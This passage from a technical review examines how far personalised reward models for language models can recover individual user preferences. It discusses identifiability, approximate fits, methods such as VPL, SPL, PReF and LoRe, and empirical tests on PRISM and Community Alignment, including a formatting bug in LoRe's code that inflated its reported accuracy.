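If we subtract their average from the three rewards, we can represent them as a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin, each marking where two of the rewards are equal, divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. The pairwise probabilities give the distance from the mean to each line in standard deviations. If we then rescale the plane so that the Gaussian has equal spread in all directions, the probabilities of the wedges give the angles between the lines. These distances and angles determine the means and Σ. For more than three responses, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues apply the same argument to each triple and use the pairs that triples share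 to put all the rewards on one scale.

Their estimator needs data on roughly n² of the about n³/6 triples, up to logarithmic factors. But their model, like others without features, can't predict preferences about newly generated text. Chidambaram and colleagues use features but have to assume that the features are known and correct.

### Fitting one reward to everyone

Most reward models ignore differences between users, which can look harmless when the overall fit is good. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on aggregate preference data, simulates two subgroups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the answers had weights near zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 on the population's overall choices but 0.06 to 0.07 on the choices within each subgroup. As the differences between subgroups grew, the ratio of within-group error to overall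 error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

*Position* attributes the gap to a failure of identifiability, arguing that no amount of aggregate data can determine both the sizes of conflicting subgroups and what each one wants. This is right for exactly opposed groups, as the 60–40 example shows. The simulation, however, mainly shows the error from fitting one set of weights to two groups. A single set of weights would predict opposed groups badly even if the data identified both groups perfectly.

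The paper recommends that work on serving diverse users report the make-up of the subgroups, the uncertainty about preferences within each one, the size of the identification gap, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of groups. The last of these seems especially useful because, in the 60–40 example, it would show that the same data fit anything from no opposition to a 40% minority.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that even the average reward across users is, in general, impossible to learn from anonymous preferences. Suppose 90% of users prefer A by one unit of reward and 10% prefer B by 20 units. About 66% of choices favour A, yet the average reward is 1.1 units higher for B. About 66% of choices would also favour A if everyone preferred it by 0.65 units, but A would then have the higher average reward. The paper finds that direct preference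 optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model, follows the Borda count in such cases. It favours the responses that would beat a randomly chosen alternative most often, whether or not they have the highest average reward.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves, however, that when utilities are linear in known features, one binary answer per person is enough to identify the average user vector w̄, and therefore the average reward. Under Bradley–Terry, we can see this from pairs whose feature difference δ is small. The logistic function is nearly straight around zero, so the share choosing A is about ½ + w̄·δ/4. Each person's preference then counts in proportion to its strength. Estimating w̄ this way would take a great many answers, because these pairs all split close to 50–50.

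### Careless answers and weak preferences

Even when each answer is labeled with the user who gave it, binary choices can make it hard to tell what a person wants from how carefully they answer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who occasionally see two responses and click the better one. These users know what they wanted from their own question, but nobody pays them to read both responses carefully. The usual checks for careless answers don't work, since a platform can't choose its users' questions or make them answer twice.

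Cai and Li give user j an attentiveness η_j between 0 and 1. If a fully attentive user would choose A with probability p, user j chooses it with probability

½ + η_j(p − ½).

A user with attentiveness η_j = 0 answers by coin toss. A user who chooses A 60% of the time may be fully attentive and prefer A in 60% of cases, or may always prefer A but have an attentiveness of 0.2. We can't tell which is true by measuring their overall rate of choosing A more precisely.

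The proposed remedy is to generate the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's response 80% of the time and user j does so 65% of the time, then user j's attentiveness is η_j = (0.65 − 0.50)/(0.80 − 0.50) = 0.5. Developers can then discard the answers of users with low attentiveness.

This works only if they know the 80%. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of expert labels, but that may not be enough when the two models are similar. With 50 labels and a true rate of 60%, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and the true rate is only 10 points above chance. The error wouldn't change which users look most attentive, but it could badly misplace the cut-off for discarding answers.

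A more basic problem is that Cai and Li's analysis assumes the same rate for everyone. An attentive user who prefers the weaker model's short answers half the time would look like someone answering at random. Filtering would then remove people whose tastes differ from the majority's. When this assumption fails, Cai and Li suggest grouping users or accounting for their prompts. This would help with differences in what people ask, but not necessarily with differences in taste.

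Using the content of the responses could help more. Someone who answers 80% of questions by coin toss will never choose A more than 60% of the time, however much better A is, while someone with weak preferences will choose A nearly every time if the feature difference is large enough. A history that includes some very unequal pairs can therefore distinguish the two, but not if carelessness shrinks all of a user's log-odds by the same factor, which is the scale ambiguity again.

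### What longer labelled histories add

A second answer from each person can distinguish populations that look identical from single answers. In the example of camps with weights of ±1 and ±2 on brevity, single answers to a pair that differs by one unit of brevity split 50–50 in both populations. If each person answers twice, their two answers match 61% of the time in the mild population (±1) and 79% of the time in the strong one (±2).

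Asking each person two different questions also works. If answers are coded as +1 and −1, the product of one person's answers to two pairs with small feature differences δ₁ and δ₂ averages about (w·δ₁)(w·δ₂)/4. This gives the variances and covariances of the weights, which don't cancel out when users have opposite preferences. Higher-order terms give the remaining moments, so two linked binary answers per person can determine the whole distribution under the same kind of conditions as a three-way choice. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* likewise proves that two binary answers per voter, or a single graded answer, are enough.

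With infinitely many users, two binary answers from each are enough if developers know which answers came from the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues' claim in their abstract that binary comparisons are insufficient with infinitely many users and finite data from each is therefore too broad. Their proof covers only one answer per user.

Developers still need enough varied comparisons from each person to learn that person's tastes, and Chidambaram and colleagues consider collecting them impractical when there are many features.

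If users fall into a few types, a short history can be enough to identify a user's type. Suppose two types are equally common, and on each of several pairs the first type chooses A with probability 88% and the second with probability 12%. After one choice of A, the probability that a user belongs to the first type is 88%. After three in a row, it is 99.7%. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm sorts users this way, by multiplying the probabilities of each user's answers under each type.

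They also ran the algorithm on simulated users from four countries, whose answers followed national opinion polls, with 32 questions per user. Averaged over the countries, it predicted 73.5% of choices, compared with 74.0% for models trained with the countries known and 73.0% for one model for everyone. The algorithm came close to the models trained with the countries known, but even those were only one percentage point better than the single model, so separating these users could help little.

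Even a long history of forced choices can leave a user's preferences ambiguous. If a user chooses A half the time over hundreds of repeats, developers know that the user's log-odds are zero, but not whether the user finds the choice hard or doesn't care. To find out, they would have to let the user abstain.

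## Neural feature maps, wrong dimensions and approximate fits

The uniqueness theorem for the shared-feature model applies to two models that give exactly the same choice probabilities, have the same k, and use each user's vector only as a set of weights. Developers who train a neural network on a finite set of answers rarely meet all three conditions, and what they can still recover depends on which ones fail.

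### Responses unlike any that people compared

Suppose that brevity is minus the length of a response in hundreds of words, and that nobody has compared responses longer than 300 words. Let φ consist of brevity and formality, and let φ′ be the same except that its first feature is

brevity + 2 max(0, length/100 − 3).

The added term is a single rectified linear unit, a standard component of neural networks, and it equals zero for every response in the data. Both maps therefore fit the answers equally well. But suppose user 1, who cares only about brevity, chooses between a 300-word response and a 500-word one. Under φ, the responses' first features are −3 and −5, so the user picks the shorter one 88% of the time. Under φ′, they are −3 and −1, so the user picks the shorter one 12% of the time. No change of basis removes this disagreement, because the maps already match on the shorter responses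 and any R other than the identity would break that match.

Such errors matter most when developers train a language model on the fitted rewards, because training pushes the model toward high-scoring responses. Under φ′, a 1,000-word response has a first feature of 4, which is higher than that of any short response. The model would therefore learn to write long responses for a user who wants short ones.

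A network can also use different axes for different kinds of prompt. Suppose programmers answer only questions about code, and poets answer only questions about poems. If the network swaps the brevity and formality axes on poems, and the poets' weights swap to match, the model still predicts everyone's answers correctly. A new user who shows a preference for brevity on code questions would then get formal poems. Developers can prevent this by recruiting people who answer both kinds of question, as long as those people's vectors span all k dimensions.

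Roeder and colleagues found encouraging results for inputs like those in the data. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts to match patches of small photographs. They measured the mean canonical correlation between the two feature maps, which is 1 if each map is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if the maps are uncorrelated. This correlation rose as they added data and widened the networks from 64 hidden units to 8,192.

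With a neural feature map, developers can hope to recover reward differences and the features up to a change of basis, but only on the kinds of responses that people compared.

### When predictions are close but not equal

Let the rows of W and W′ be the user vectors of two models, and let e_p list the differences between the models' log-odds on pair p, with one entry per user:

Wδ_p = W′δ′_p + e_p.

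If the users in W span all k dimensions, multiplying by the pseudo-inverse W⁺ gives

δ_p − W⁺W′δ′_p = W⁺e_p, so ‖δ_p − W⁺W′δ′_p‖ ≤ ‖e_p‖/σ_min(W),

where σ_min(W) is the smallest singular value of W. An error of size ε in the log-odds can therefore become an error of ε/σ_min(W) in the features.

For example, take two users with the vectors (1, 0.05) and (1, −0.05), who both like brevity and barely differ on formality. The matrix of their vectors has singular values 1.41 and 0.07. Suppose two models share these user vectors, but their log-odds on one pair differ by 0.05 for the first user and −0.05 for the second. Then ‖e_p‖ is 0.07, and each user's choice probability differs between the models by at most about one percentage point. But the pair's feature difference differs by 0.07/0.07 = 1, a full unit of formality. If the log-odds had differed by 0.05 for both users, the feature difference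 would have differed by only 0.05, in brevity.

The missing unit of formality would hardly affect the existing users, but for a newcomer with the vector (0, 1), it would make an even choice look like a 73–27 one.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove a similar bound for classifiers and next-word predictors, which also multiply two sets of learned vectors. The mismatch in one set is at most a constant times the error in the logits (the scores that the model converts to probabilities), divided by the smallest singular value of the other set. Park and colleagues instead assume, as part of their uniqueness assumption, that small errors in rewards mean small errors in features.

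Training, however, minimises log loss rather than errors in log-odds, and log loss is insensitive to such errors when choices are nearly certain. If the true log-odds are 0 and the model's are 1, the average loss per answer rises by 0.12. If the true log-odds are 6 and the model's are 12, it rises by only 0.012, although the error is six times as large.

This excess loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the features stay far from linearly related. They build two classifiers that put the same clusters of inputs in different positions, then lengthen the label vectors so that both become nearly certain of the same answers. In their simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89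 to 0.0001 while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

The bound improves if no choice is nearly certain. In their later paper, Nielsen and colleagues show that if every probability is at least τ, the squared error in the logits is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. They find this bound too weak to be useful in practice, because models with many labels give most of them tiny probabilities. The problem is less severe for two-way comparisons. If both models keep every probability between 5% and 95%, the slope of the logistic function is at least 0.0475, so the squared error in the log-odds is at most 2/0.0475 = 42 times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.001 then allows a root-mean-square error of about 0.2 in the log-odds. Detecting an excess this small would take roughly 8,000 held-out comparisons.

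The table shows how large the resulting feature error could be in the earlier populations of 1,000 users and eight features, where every user vector has length 1.

| Population | Error in log-odds | Possible error in features |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over eight directions | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 90% of squared length on one direction, the rest evenly spread | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| Only one user cares about humour | 0.2 | 6.5 |

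These are worst cases, but in the last row the bound guarantees almost nothing about humour.

It is less clear how often trained networks come close to the worst case. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues gives an example from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs of one network had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one put trucks between cars and ships and the other put them between cars and horses. The mean canonical correlation was 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so they made quite different predictions. The example therefore shows only that nearly equal test losses don't imply similar predictions, which is a weaker point than the theorem's. In another experiment, on simulated data, wider networks learned more similar predictions and features.

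The 2026 experiments are closer to the theorem. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher on a simulated task with seven labels. All the networks were right 99.9% of the time. Students that minimised KL divergence had a mean canonical correlation of 0.58 with the teacher, compared with 0.999 for students that matched its logits. The logit-matching students also ended with lower KL divergence, so part of the gap may be because they were easier to train.

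Developers can't copy this remedy directly, because people supply choices, not log-odds. They can at least include plenty of pairs on which people are divided, where log loss is most sensitive to errors in the log-odds. An approximate fit still recovers reward differences for existing users approximately if choices aren't too predictable. It recovers the feature space, and the features up to a change of basis, only in directions where users' weights are large enough.

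### Too few features

Suppose we fit the three users of the running example with one feature instead of two, choosing the rank-1 table closest to the true log-odds in squared error.

| | Pair 1, true | Pair 1, fitted | Pair 2, true | Pair 2, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 (brevity) | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.28 |
| User 2 (formality) | 0 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.83 |
| User 3 (both) | 1 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.11 |

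The single feature is mostly formality with some brevity mixed in. All three users now seem to want the same thing to different degrees. User 1's strong preference in the first pair almost disappears from the fit, and collecting more answers would not restore it.

When k is too small, the fitted features also depend on which pairs people saw, whereas with the right k, any sufficiently varied set of pairs leads to the same feature space. If the second pair differed by half a unit of formality instead of two, the best single feature would mostly follow brevity. With too small a k, none of the four targets is fully recovered, and developers get an approximation to the reward differences that is good on average but can be poor for people with unusual tastes.

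The directions that remain can still be genuine. Nielsen and colleagues trained students with 2 to 10 features to imitate a bird classifier with 10. Students that matched the teacher's logits had high canonical correlations with the teacher at every size. As the number of features grew, linear classifiers could predict more of the birds' attributes from the students' features.

### Too many features

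Extra features don't harm predictions if the log-odds are exact, because their surplus parts cancel out. But with real answers, the extra features fit noise.

Suppose 1,000 users each judge the same 1,000 pairs once, and we code the answers as +2 and −2 so that the average answer approximates the log-odds when they are small. Noise alone gives the matrix of answers singular values of up to about 2(√1,000 + √1,000) = 126. A feature that typically shifts the log-odds by 0.05 contributes a singular value of about 50. If eight other features are much stronger, a ninth fitted feature will capture noise instead of this weak feature.

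Comparing two training runs can expose surplus features, because the noise they fit is unlikely to be the same in new data. The guarantee on canonical correlation in the 2026 paper by Nielsen and colleagues also fails here. It is

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(kμ_k),

where d² is the mean squared error in the logits and μ_k is the k-th largest eigenvalue of their covariance. If k exceeds the true number of features, μ_k is close to zero and the bound says nothing, even about the features that both runs found. A high correlation can mislead too: Roeder and colleagues warn that noisy dimensions can produce spuriously high values, and they keep only the strongest principal components before comparing networks.

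Fitting too many features usually harms prediction less than fitting too few. Barreto and colleagues, for example, fitted 32 features to simulated people who judged by 13, and accuracy for newcomers still rose to 79%. The larger fitted space still contains the true feature space, though each newcomer has to give more answers. However, the true features are no longer identified up to a change of basis, because a k × k matrix can mix them with noise.

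### User codes that enter through a neural network

Variational preference learning (VPL) drops the assumption that users differ only in their weights. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a code z and compute the reward r(x, y, z) with a neural network that takes the response's embedding and the code together. A second network, the encoder, reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over z. Training maximises

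average log-likelihood of the choices − β × KL(user's distribution, standard Gaussian).

The penalty discourages the encoder from storing more about a user than the answers justify.

Codes in this model are even less identifiable than user vectors in the shared-feature model. For any invertible function g, we can replace each z with g(z) and the reward function with r(x, y, g⁻¹(z)) without changing any reward. In the shared-feature model g had to be linear, which preserved relations such as user 3 = user 1 + user 2, but a nonlinear g can break them.

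The Gaussian penalty doesn't solve this. Suppose codes have two entries, and we rotate each one about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. A standard Gaussian looks the same afterwards, but users who were on a straight line now lie on a spiral. (The encoder treats the entries of a code as independent, which may limit such distortions for users with few answers. For a user with many answers, the distribution is almost a point and the limit hardly matters.)

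Poddar and colleagues show a plot in which codes cluster by user type. Tight, well-separated clusters stay separate if g is continuous, so the plot is good evidence that the encoder can distinguish the types, but the distances between clusters mean little.

The codes can also carry no information at all. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) finds that VPL often suffers from posterior collapse, in which the encoder outputs the same distribution for everyone and the reward network does not use it, leaving a single reward for the whole population. The paper proposes swap-guided preference learning (SPL) to fix this. The tests used simulated users who choose by one of two or four criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter language model and the share of code entries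 that vary between users.

| Types of user | Single reward | VPL | VPL, varying entries | SPL | SPL, varying entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 62.25% | 62.37% | 88% | 63.28% | 93% |
| Four | 57.07% | 57.03% | 0% | 61.56% | 82% |

With four types, VPL collapsed at every value of β tested, for both this model and an 8-billion-parameter one. With two types, VPL avoided collapse on this model but beat the single reward by only 0.12 points, so codes that vary don't necessarily carry useful information about preferences.

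Poddar and colleagues had reported much better results with GPT-2, an older language model, reaching 74.75% against 49.84% for two types of user and 61.49% against 53.48% for four. They had removed pairs on which all users agreed. In the later test, the single reward reached 62%, which suggests that many pairs had an answer common to both types. That would leave fewer differences for the codes to capture.

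Kim and Kim suspect that collapse happens partly because noisy answers about complex text make the codes unreliable, so the reward network learns to ignore them, and partly because the network can already predict many choices from the text alone. The penalty is unlikely to be the main cause. Identifying one of four types takes only a few nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and the largest β was 0.00003, so the penalty would be around 0.0001 per comparison. Almost any improvement in fit would outweigh it. SPL's higher accuracy shows that the answers contained information about the types, so collapse looks like a failure of estimation rather than identifiability.

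SPL is based on a test in which Kim and Kim swapped the chosen and rejected response in each of a user's comparisons, creating an imaginary user with opposite tastes. When VPL worked, the mean of the code changed sign and its variance stayed the same, but when VPL collapsed, neither changed. SPL adds a term to the training loss that encourages the same pattern as when VPL worked. It also uses a more flexible distribution for the codes and a reward network that adjusts how much it relies on them.

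In the shared-feature model, reversing every preference turns w_u into −w_u, so the mirroring is automatic. Imposing mirroring on a neural model restores only that one property of the shared-feature model. The spiral transformation above also maps opposite codes to opposite codes, so SPL does not rule it out. Kim and Kim call their codes identifiable, but this can only mean that different types of user get different codes.

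*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* attributes collapse to sparse answers and to inferring each user in isolation. Its method keeps the encoder but returns to a weighted sum of shared reward functions. Each reward function has its own Gaussian in the space of codes, and a user's weights depend on how close the user's distribution is to each Gaussian. The penalty measures distance from the mixture of these K Gaussians instead of from a single standard one. If a user's distribution matches one of them exactly, the penalty is at most ln K, or 2.1 nats for K = 8, so users can have distinctive codes without a large penalty.

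In this repaired model, the features can again be identifiable up to a change of basis if the users and comparison pairs are varied enough. In VPL and SPL, only reward differences are identifiable, and only if the codes haven't collapsed.

### A separate function for each user

Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model user i's score for item j as g_i(η_j), where η_j contains the item's r hidden features and g_i is an arbitrary smooth function. One user might like formality up to a point and dislike it beyond that, while another might care only whether it passes some level.

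The table of choice probabilities then has only approximately low rank. Fan and colleagues approximate each user's function with R standard functions, such as polynomials, which leaves an error of order R^(−s). The exponent s is the smoothness of the functions (roughly, how many derivatives they have) divided by 2r, because each probability depends on two items with r features each. With smoothness 8, s is 2 when items have two hidden features and 0.5 when they have eight.

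Choosing R therefore poses the same problem as choosing k. Doubling R raises the bound on the average estimation error by a factor of at least 1.4, and it cuts the approximation error by a factor of 4 when s is 2 but 1.4 when s is 0.5. The theory also requires the approximation error to be much smaller than 1/√m, where m is the larger of the number of users and the number of item pairs. With 1,000 users and 100 items, there are 4,950 pairs, so the error must be well below 0.014. Ignoring constants, R must then exceed about 8 when s is 2 and 4,950 when s is 0.5. In the second case R is larger than the number of users, so the table no longer has low rank in any useful sense.

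When the conditions hold, Fan and colleagues recover reward differences by fitting a low-rank table of probabilities to the answers, converting the entries to log-odds, and averaging these to get scores that sum to zero for each user. They bound the largest error in any single score, whereas most earlier results bound only the average error. They also provide confidence intervals for whether a particular user prefers one item to another. But each pair of items has its own column in the table, so users have to judge overlapping sets of items, and the method can't score newly generated text.

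The other targets cannot be recovered, because we can replace every η_j with h(η_j), for any smooth invertible h with a smooth inverse, and adjust each g_i to compensate. R also does not count the criteria people use. The table could need many dimensions even if everyone judged by formality alone, because each person's liking for it could rise and fall in a different way. A high fitted rank may mean that people use many criteria, or that they respond to a few criteria in complicated ways.

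## Tests on real and simulated preference data

The shared-feature model is useful for personalisation only if people's tastes vary along a few common directions and each person's answers are enough to estimate their position along them. High accuracy from a personalised model is weak evidence of this, because the model also learns preferences that everyone shares. A fair test is to compare it with a single reward fitted to the same answers, or to predict each person's choices using somebody else's user vector. If neither substitution lowers accuracy, the individual weights aren't improving the predictions.

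### Two datasets of real people

Many tests on real people use PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 crowdworkers talked to language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the responses (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Each rating carries an anonymous ID. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four responses, each from a different model. They then continued with the model they had rated highest and rated two new responses at every turn.

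This produced 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations, which averaged 3.4 turns. Rating four responses gives six pairs but only three independent differences, so PRISM contains about 41,000 independent comparisons, or 27 per person. By the earlier count of unknowns, 1,500 people would each have to give about 30 exact log-odds to determine eight linear features of a 4,096-number embedding. PRISM has slightly fewer comparisons per person, and they are noisy. Because people wrote their own prompts, they also rarely judged the same responses.

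Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected a second dataset, Community Alignment, partly to provide this overlap.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 75 | 5 |
| Judgements | 68,371 ratings | 233,319 comparisons |
| Overlap between users | Almost none | At least 10 raters for each of 2,582 response sets |
| Candidate responses | Drawn separately from 21 models | Generated together, with instructions to represent diverse values |

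Another reason Zhang and colleagues collected new data was their finding that ordinary sampling from language models produces responses too similar to reveal differences in values. For everyday prompts, a set of four samples included a response reflecting traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking one model for four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. A failure to find individual tastes in PRISM might therefore be due to the similarity of its responses.

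To show that people differ, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, using responses written to represent opposite values. Individual scores varied widely in every country, but some of this spread must be noise. Each person saw about 14 relevant prompts, or seven for each of two value dimensions if the prompts were evenly split. Choosing at random among the three curated responses would give scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers would have to separate this noise from lasting differences between people to show how much there is to personalise.

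### Role-played users

Shenfeld and colleagues mostly tested PReF on simulated users. For their Attributes dataset, they defined seven attributes, such as length, each with two opposite traits. Each simulated user had one trait from each of two attributes, which gives 84 possible users. A language model played each user and made 100 choices.

PReF predicted the choices of new users much better than a single shared reward, even with fewer than ten answers from each. PReF also used the learned rewards to select responses, which a language model compared with the original model's responses. PReF's selections won 77% of the time with five answers per user and 85% with 20. The variational model, VPL, did about as well with five answers but didn't improve beyond 80%, and PAL reached 61%.

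Shenfeld and colleagues added synthetic labels to PRISM by having language models play its participants, with 50 simulated preferences per prompt. With 40 answers per user, accuracy improved little beyond six features, and the singular values of the training table levelled off at about the same point. These results are a sensible basis for choosing k, but they reflect distinctions that the language models made while playing people, so they don't show that the real participants differ in about six ways.

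Simulated preferences can differ from those of the people they are meant to represent. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of 497 PRISM participants and asked it to rank four conversations that each person had already ranked. Its top choice matched the person's 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the simulated users held their own conversations, agreement fell to 32%. For comparison, the conversation people rated highest was also the one they ranked first 69% of the time.

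Yet the simulations reproduced the average popularity of the four models with correlations of at least 0.98. Role-play therefore seems to capture shared taste much better than individual taste, which makes it a poor substitute for people in a test of user vectors.

PReF's simulations are more informative about estimation. Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models for each version of the method. Replacing the singular value decomposition with random starting values made the results vary much more, especially for new users. Removing the L2 penalty on user vectors also increased the variation.

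### What a win over a default response measures

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using features learned from the role-played users. Each volunteer compared responses to 30 prompts, and the first 15 comparisons determined the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, one response came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. Volunteers chose the adapted response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

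The result shows that volunteers preferred the adapted responses, but not that using each volunteer's own weights was the reason. If most volunteers preferred more detail than GPT-4o gave by default, adding detail for everyone could have produced the same win rate. To measure the effect of individual weights, the study would need a third response adapted to the volunteers' average weights or to another volunteer's weights.

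Kirk and colleagues come closer to this comparison. They invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- an off-the-shelf Llama model with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM answers together;
- a personalised version, which also had a learned input for each person, built as a weighted sum of shared components;
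- a Llama model with a prompt describing the person.

The personalised version applies the shared-feature idea inside the language model. Its components and user weights affect the text directly, without a separate reward model.

| Model | Chosen after the first response | Rating compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
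| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompt describing the person | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Pooled fine-tuning achieved about three-quarters of the personalised model's improvement without using any information about who each person was. The remaining difference of 1.5 points on the 0 to 100 rating scale was statistically significant, but the difference in people's final rankings was not (p = 0.31). In the analysis of first choices, the personalised model's odds were 1.12 against the pooled model (a 53% win rate) and 1.46 against the original model (59%). Without the pooled model for comparison, the whole advantage over the original model would have appeared to come from personalisation.

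Both fine-tuned models improved partly because they wrote longer responses. Each additional 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. This is some evidence of an individual effect, but the two methods also differ in how they train the model, so swapping learned inputs between people would be a more direct test.

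### Separating shared taste from individual taste

Eldagla and colleagues measured how much individual deviations contribute to accuracy within a single fitted reward model. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, splits each user vector into a population part and a per-user deviation δ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero after fitting leaves only the population part, and the resulting change in accuracy is the deviations' contribution.

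The Community Alignment experiment used data from 200 people who answered in English, with a median of 225 pairs per person. The text embeddings came from Skywork, an existing reward model trained for general quality. The test pairs came from conversation turns held out from training.

The original Skywork reward predicted 64.0% of choices. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 percentage points (standard deviation 0.4 across fits). The per-user deviations contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 points, so the whole improvement came from learning what the group liked.

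The deviations gave no measurable benefit at any of the nine penalty strengths that Eldagla and colleagues tried. These included zero, which matters because a heavy penalty on the deviations could have suppressed real differences between users. The deviations also didn't help when the test covered only the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the features and the population direction on 140 users and learned new deviations for the other 60. The population direction alone predicted 66.6% of these 60 users' choices, compared with 63.8% for the Skywork reward.

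| Pairs from each new user | Accuracy with a personal deviation | Change from the population direction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65.4% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 65.5% | −1.1 points |
| 25 | 66.3% | −0.3 points |
| 50 | 66.1% | −0.5 points |

Five pairs mostly taught the model noise. More pairs reduced the damage without producing a gain.

PRISM gave a similar result. The population direction predicted 63.3% of choices, compared with 59.0% for Skywork. On both datasets, replacing a user's fitted direction with a randomly chosen user's made almost no difference.

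### Stable predictions from unstable vectors

The fitted population direction varied little with the random starting point, but more with how the data were split. Eldagla and colleagues fitted it to 941 Community Alignment users from ten random starting points, and after 10,000 training steps the average cosine between the fitted directions was 0.9999. Across five different splits into training and test data, the average cosine was 0.86.

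Directions fitted to two halves of the population, with no users in common, had a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores on held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction.

These results are compatible because the two responses in a pair barely differ along some embedding directions. The answers determined the population's reward differences well but left much of the 4,096-number vector undetermined.

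This makes it hard to interpret the small cosine (0.05 on Community Alignment) between the vector and the original Skywork reward. Eldagla and colleagues cite it as part of their evidence that they found a distinct direction. But the two rewards' scores correlated at 0.75, so they agreed far more than the cosine suggests. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the population direction added something.

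The per-user directions were about as stable as the population direction, but only because they nearly coincided with it.

### A formatting fault in LoRe's code

LoRe had appeared to predict individual choices much better than this. Eldagla and colleagues found that its released code passed the chosen response to the chat template as ordinary text but the rejected response as a Python list, which added brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore find the chosen response by checking for brackets, without learning anything about preferences.

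The held-out data had the same fault, so testing on new pairs didn't expose it. Correcting the format reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, roughly the level of the original reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers, in private correspondence, attributed the higher published accuracies to this fault.

The fault also made every basis reward converge on the same direction, which detected brackets. Someone looking only at the fitted features might have concluded that everyone shared one dominant taste. A comparison with a single shared reward would have raised suspicion, because that reward could also have reached 98%.

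A second fault affected the reward direction that LoRe used as a reference. The code was supposed to extract the pretrained reward model's final scoring layer but took a column from an internal layer instead. Eldagla and colleagues corrected both faults before comparing the methods.

On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored 3.2 points below Skywork at ranks of five or more. It predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the data. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 72.5% of training choices and 67% of new ones. The paper attributes the difference to regularisation, which seems right, since LoRe nearly matched Skywork when it had only one feature and little room to memorise. LoRe's simplex constraint can't explain why it did worse with more features.

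### Does personalisation help in other studies?

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared several personalised methods with a shared reward in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained each method on 1,232 people from PRISM and tested it on 139 others. The shared reward predicted 64.5% of choices. PReF, which they had modified to score single responses, came closest at 62.7%, followed by PAL at 62.5%. LoRe reached 56.5%, or 60.3% with a different training schedule.

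The main comparison gives higher accuracies, 77.9% for the shared reward and 74.3% for PReF, but it uses only one test pair per person. With 139 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the smaller gap on the full test set is more credible.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected 723 PRISM participants and kept prompts and response pairs that seemed likely to divide opinion, which should favour personalisation. An ordinary reward model still did better than VPL and PAL, although it had the advantage of training on the unfiltered data. Adding a written description of each user to the ordinary model made no clear difference.

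*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that its personalised method improved accuracy on PRISM by 1.7 points over a shared reward, averaged over known and new users.

| PRISM comparison | Shared reward | Personalised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rezk and colleagues, best personalised method | 64.5% | 62.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues, ordinary model with user descriptions added | 64.3% | 63.1% |
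| *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* | 60.1% | 61.8% |

The rows use different language models and selections of data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The second row is for a model with 8 billion parameters. With 70 billion, the user descriptions raised accuracy from 63.5% to 64.0%, well within the margin of error.

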